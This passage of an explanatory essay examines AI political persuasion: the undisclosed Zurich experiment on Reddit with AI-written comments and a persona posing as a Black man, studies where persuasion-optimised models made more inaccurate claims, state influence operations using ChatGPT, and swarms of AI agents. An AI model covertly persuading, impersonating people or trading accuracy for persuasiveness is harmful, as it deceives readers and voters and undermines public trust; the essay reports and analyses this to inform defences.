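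The university at first said that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate, though it formally warned the lead researcher. Retraction Watch later learned that the team had not followed recommendations from the university's ethics committee. The team had also falsely told the language models that the participants had consented. Reddit announced formal legal demands, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reported that the researchers then apologised, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data. The delta rates therefore come from a short abstract that never became a full paper.

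### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Much larger experiments with willing participants give firmer numbers. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Each participant rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The effect is the difference between the participants' average final rating and a control group's, so a 10-point effect does not mean that one person in ten changed sides.

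Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 shifted people's views by roughly 10 points, compared with about 7 for a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. The researchers also tested what makes a model more persuasive.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---:|---|
| Ten times more computation in training | +1.6 points | Increased when later training was the same |
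| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Choosing the reply most likely to persuade (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 points | −16 points for the newer GPT-4o |
| Personalising the arguments | +0.4 points | Not reported |
| Training on successful conversations (open models) | +0.3 points, not significant | +4.9 points |

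Personalisation made little difference here, as in the Reddit study. Training a model to imitate successful arguments didn't help much in either study. Choosing among many candidate replies did help, perhaps because it selects replies for how well they persuade people rather than how closely they resemble past successes.

The methods that worked best led models to make more factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. In the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training, the effect was 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4, and the model made 22.1 claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6. But 29.7% of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Participants therefore received between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one on average.

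The errors themselves do not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to invent information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. People apparently respond to the number of facts and rarely check them. A model pushed to supply more facts also makes more mistakes. A platform or developer would therefore not necessarily lose much engagement by removing false claims.

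Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, had a model argue for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential race and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The conversations shifted people's preferences by more than traditional video adverts typically do, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Nature Asia (2025) quoted a commentary warning that gaps in models' knowledge can lead them to spread inaccuracies unevenly between the two sides, even under instructions to be truthful.

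Research in 2026 made the models look even more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) extended the finding from attitudes to behaviour.

These experiments guarantee the model an audience. In the British study, people stayed for seven exchanges on average, although they could leave after two and still be paid. But they had signed up for a survey, unlike people scrolling through a feed. The voters in Lin's experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the results may not apply to covert persuasion, where people are less guarded but also less attentive.

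### Where the comparison with fake reviews holds

Readers were no better at noticing machine-written arguments than machine-written reviews. The Zurich team reported that nobody on r/ChangeMyView voiced a suspicion that AI had written the team's comments. Detection software would have more text to analyze, since the comments had a median length of 226 words, while the average Trustpilot review has 33. The detector in the earlier illustration, which caught 17% of short reviews, would catch about 78% of comments this long. But it would still flag members who had asked a chatbot to tidy up their own arguments.

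The accounts left better clues. They posted an average of 46 comments each, and half of all the comments had between 200 and 256 words, which is unusually regular for people arguing online. Links between accounts, which exposed Amazon sellers, would have helped less because the Zurich comments were spread over 1,515 threads, and two accounts rarely commented in the same one. The researchers did not care which threads they joined, but a campaign for a single cause has less choice because its accounts have to join the same debates.

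Slow removal helps persuaders even more than it helps sellers. A fake review can bring in buyers for weeks, but most people read a discussion soon after it starts. If the number of new readers in a thread halves every day, a comment deleted after a week has already reached 99% of its audience. A platform that removes comments this slowly can still punish the account, but it prevents almost none of the persuasion.

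Counts of removed influence operations are as hard to interpret as counts of removed reviews. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), but that number does not show whether such operations are becoming more common.

A forum can also profit from comments that nobody should trust, because lively threads keep people on the site. The Zurich accounts earned over 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of how well other users receive someone's contributions. But Reddit has reasons to object. Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, which is the forum's version of the mistrust effect. Reddit also lets OpenAI train models on its content,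 and undisclosed machine text makes that content less valuable as a record of how people argue.

### Where it breaks down

The most useful barrier to fake reviews is the cost of a real purchase, which marketplaces can impose by asking for proof of purchase. A political comment involves no purchase, so it needs only an account and a few cents' worth of text. A platform could check that each account belongs to a different person, which would make large campaigns more expensive, as a purchase badge does. But the check wouldn't show whether the person was sincere, and it could silence people who have good reason to stay anonymous.

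Someone who buys a bad humidifier finds out when it leaks and may leave a one-star review. A reader who comes to believe a false claim about immigration may never have an experience that contradicts it. In that case, other readers get no warning, and the platform gets no later evidence to test its filter against. The platform also loses little trust, because people who don't know they were misled have no reason to leave. On r/ChangeMyView, users became angry only after the moderators revealed the experiment.

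Sellers stop buying fake reviews when the cost exceeds the extra profit. A government that wants to weaken support for Ukraine has no such break-even point, so doubling the price of each comment may halve the number it can buy but won't persuade it to stop. Fines and demotion in search results are also less effective, because they work by removing profit. But such a client cannot easily tell whether it is getting anything for its money, since changes in opinion are harder to track than a seller's sales after he buys 20 reviews. Contractors can therefore exaggerate their success, and the client may go on paying for posts that nobody reads.

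Political deception also harms people who never use the platform. A fake review misleads Amazon's own customer, and Amazon loses business if she shops elsewhere, but an election result changed by false posts affects everyone in the country. A platform that considers only its own losses will therefore filter less political deception than the public would want, even if it fully understands the effect on its users.

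This strengthens the case for outside regulation, but regulation is also more dangerous here. A regulator can ban bought reviews without judging the product, but to ban false political claims it would have to rule on disputed questions in which the government has an interest. Rules against hidden payment, impersonation and coordinated fake accounts avoid much of this problem because they concern who is speaking. Reddit's moderators relied on such a rule in objecting to a program presented as a Black man.

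### Many posts, few readers

OpenAI's account of two campaigns, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026), helps to separate the amount of content from its reach. OpenAI rates campaigns on a six-point "breakout scale", where 1 means that activity stayed on one platform and did not spread. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that campaigns seldom rise above 1 or 2.

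| Activity | Rating | Response |
|---|---:|---|
| False claims on X that ChatGPT user data had leaked | 1 | Little or no engagement with most posts |
| Iranian operators' social media comments | 2 | Few likes, views or replies |
| Iranian operators' articles under invented names | 4 | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |
| Russian operators' front organisation and forgeries | 5 | Fact-checks, official denials and a politician's reaction |

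The first row comes from an earlier OpenAI report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI tech and tariffs*. The two Iranian rows are the most informative because the same operators used the same tools for both. They generated batches of comments that hardly anyone read. They also invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles and pitch them to editors. One outlet that accepted the articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The articles drew few comments, so even a large potential audience does not prove influence.

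Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that an Iranian operation would have found it much harder to get its writing past editors a few years earlier. AI gave the operators prose that editors would accept. Editors who filtered submissions by the quality of the writing were relying on the signal that AI has weakened most. A video call or a check of the writer's past work would have been harder to pass.

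The Russian operation depended more on people. Its operators ran a supposed research centre whose Latin American employees wrote most of its original material, apparently without knowing whom they were working for. In most of the activity OpenAI saw, the operators used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. They also forged documents and audio clips. In one clip, a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, which led the government to deny it.

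OpenAI warned that the operators took credit for events they had not caused, as one would expect of contractors whose clients cannot measure results. The rating of 5 is similarly limited. It records a response from a member of the European Parliament, who was reacting to a long-standing dispute between Poles and Ukrainians. The scale measures how far a story spread, but not how many people believed it. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) likewise concludes that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains in question.

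OpenAI also sees only the campaigns that use its models. It learned of one Chinese operation, which had hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, from reports that someone had uploaded to ChatGPT, but the operation also used local Chinese models, according to CyberScoop. OpenAI may not detect more careful operators at all.

### Swarms and the limits of attention

Many researchers expect the next campaigns to need far fewer staff. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of groups of AI agents that work together and imitate how people behave in online communities. The paper circulated as a draft in 2025, and later work cites it as a 2026 publication.

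*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) defines a malicious swarm as several AI agents that keep up identities or roles over time, share information, adapt to how people respond and pursue a common aim with some independence. This definition excludes a person using ChatGPT to run 50 accounts and a botnet that repeats a script. It also excludes the Russian and Iranian campaigns, because people directed the work, and the Zurich accounts, because a researcher reviewed every comment and the accounts had no common political aim.

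A swarm would weaken one of the best defences against fake reviews, which relies on the same paid reviewers reappearing. A program can create as many personas as it can get accounts for. If the Zurich team had used each account only once, it would have needed about 1,500 accounts instead of 34, but no account would have shown a pattern. The cost of accounts would then matter more than the cost of text, and a platform could raise the cost of accounts by limiting what new ones can do.

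Sceptics reply that influence operations were never short of text. An operation's effect depends on how many people see a message, how much it moves them and how long the change lasts. Suppose 200,000 people see a campaign's posts, and each post moves a reader by an average of 2 points. If AI makes the posts 50% more persuasive, the average rises to 3 points. If the operators instead produce ten times as many posts for the same 200,000 people, most of the extra posts go unread. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* cites a December 2025 paper titled *For digital mass persuasion, exposure matters more than persuasiveness*. Hackenburg and colleagues also consider attention perhaps the most important limit on their own results, because the long, fact-filled conversations that worked best may be the hardest to get people to have in ordinary life.

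OpenAI's ratings fit the sceptics' view so far. The operations with the greatest reach used the existing audiences of newspapers or politicians, while those that relied on fake accounts mostly reached only each other. But a large supply of fake accounts could also win attention, because social platforms show people what others have liked and answered. A swarm whose accounts praise each other could therefore gain real exposure, much as Amazon sellers used fake reviews to raise their products in search results. The sceptics are right as long as platforms can keep fake engagement out of their rankings, which is a filtering problem similar to that of fake reviews.

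### Private conversations with a chatbot

Getting people's attention is not a problem for a chatbot, because people come to it. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, some of them about politics. No platform stands between the chatbot and the reader, so nobody else can answer a false claim or vote it down, no moderator sees it, and there is no network of accounts to examine. The company that would filter a chatbot's claims also built the chatbot, whereas Reddit could delete comments it had not written.

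The developer is therefore usually the only gatekeeper. It can train the model not to push a political view, test the model before release and check its records for misuse. But it has a conflict of interest, as platforms do with popular fake reviews, because it benefits when people enjoy the conversation and return. If another business builds a political chatbot on the model, the developer loses a paying customer by cutting that business off.

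Some chatbots have no gatekeeper. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added a program that picked its most persuasive replies. This raised the model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching an older version of the much larger GPT-4o. Anyone can run a model of this size on their own computer, where the original developer cannot see the conversations or change the rules. The operator still has to get people to talk to it, and will often need a social platform or messaging service, which then has some control over the invitation but not over the conversation that follows.

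Outsiders can test a public chatbot more easily than a platform's filter because they don't need to plant fake reviews or guess which ones are real. They can hold the same conversations with each new model, then count and check its claims, as Hackenburg's team did with more than 466,000 claims. This would show whether the standard version was becoming more persuasive or less accurate, but it would not reveal what a developer tells its model to do for particular users.

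A warning can also give users some protection. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), reading a short warning before a model tried to change their views made participants harder to persuade. A warning also helped shoppers on the imitation of Amazon. But a chatbot's developer would have to display the warning, which has an obvious commercial cost if it makes people trust the chatbot less, and covert operators will not display one at all.

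### AI-written notes that readers vote for

X has taken a different approach in Community Notes, its system of user-written corrections, by openly allowing machine-written text and letting readers judge it. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that both people and language models write notes but that only people rate them. An algorithm then chooses which notes to display, favouring those that people with different views find helpful.

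Raters scored individual AI notes higher than human ones in Li and Bakker's field study, but a smaller share of AI notes appeared on posts. X displayed 13.1% of AI notes as helpful, compared with 18.0% of human notes, and gave "not helpful" status to 1.1% of AI notes and 4.1% of human notes. Of the notes that received either status, 92% of the AI notes were helpful, compared with 81% of the human ones. AI notes had a lower display rate partly because the algorithm penalises late notes that collect few ratings. The AI writer still had a higher display rate than about 85% of human writers.

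By September 2026, machine-written notes were a large part of Community Notes on X. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) describes how outside developers can connect their own AI writers to X, and finds that these writers produce notes faster and increase the number that X displays. It cites an Indicator article reporting that eight AI bots now write half of all notes.

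X can admit these writers because readers can check a note's sources, whoever wrote it. The writers are also few and identifiable, so X can track each one's record and remove a bad one, which is hard to do with thousands of fake accounts. A restaurant site could not copy this arrangement, because readers who vote on a review cannot tell whether the reviewer ate the meal.

If only people may rate notes, the problem of fake accounts moves from writers to raters. X has to recognise programs that pose as people, and an operator who controls enough convincing fake raters on both sides of an argument could get a misleading note displayed. Requiring agreement between the two sides makes this harder, because accounts that all vote the same way would count for less.

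Votes also measure what raters find helpful, which is not quite the same as what is true. The 2025 proposal would use people's ratings to train better AI writers. In the experiments on political persuasion, choosing the replies most likely to change people's minds made models more persuasive and slightly less accurate. Training AI writers to win votes might have the same effect on their notes. Disagreement among raters protects against a partisan slant, but a confident mistake can still get through if neither side notices it. X could watch for this by having professional fact-checkers examine a random sample of displayed notes and publishing the error rates for human and AI writers separately.
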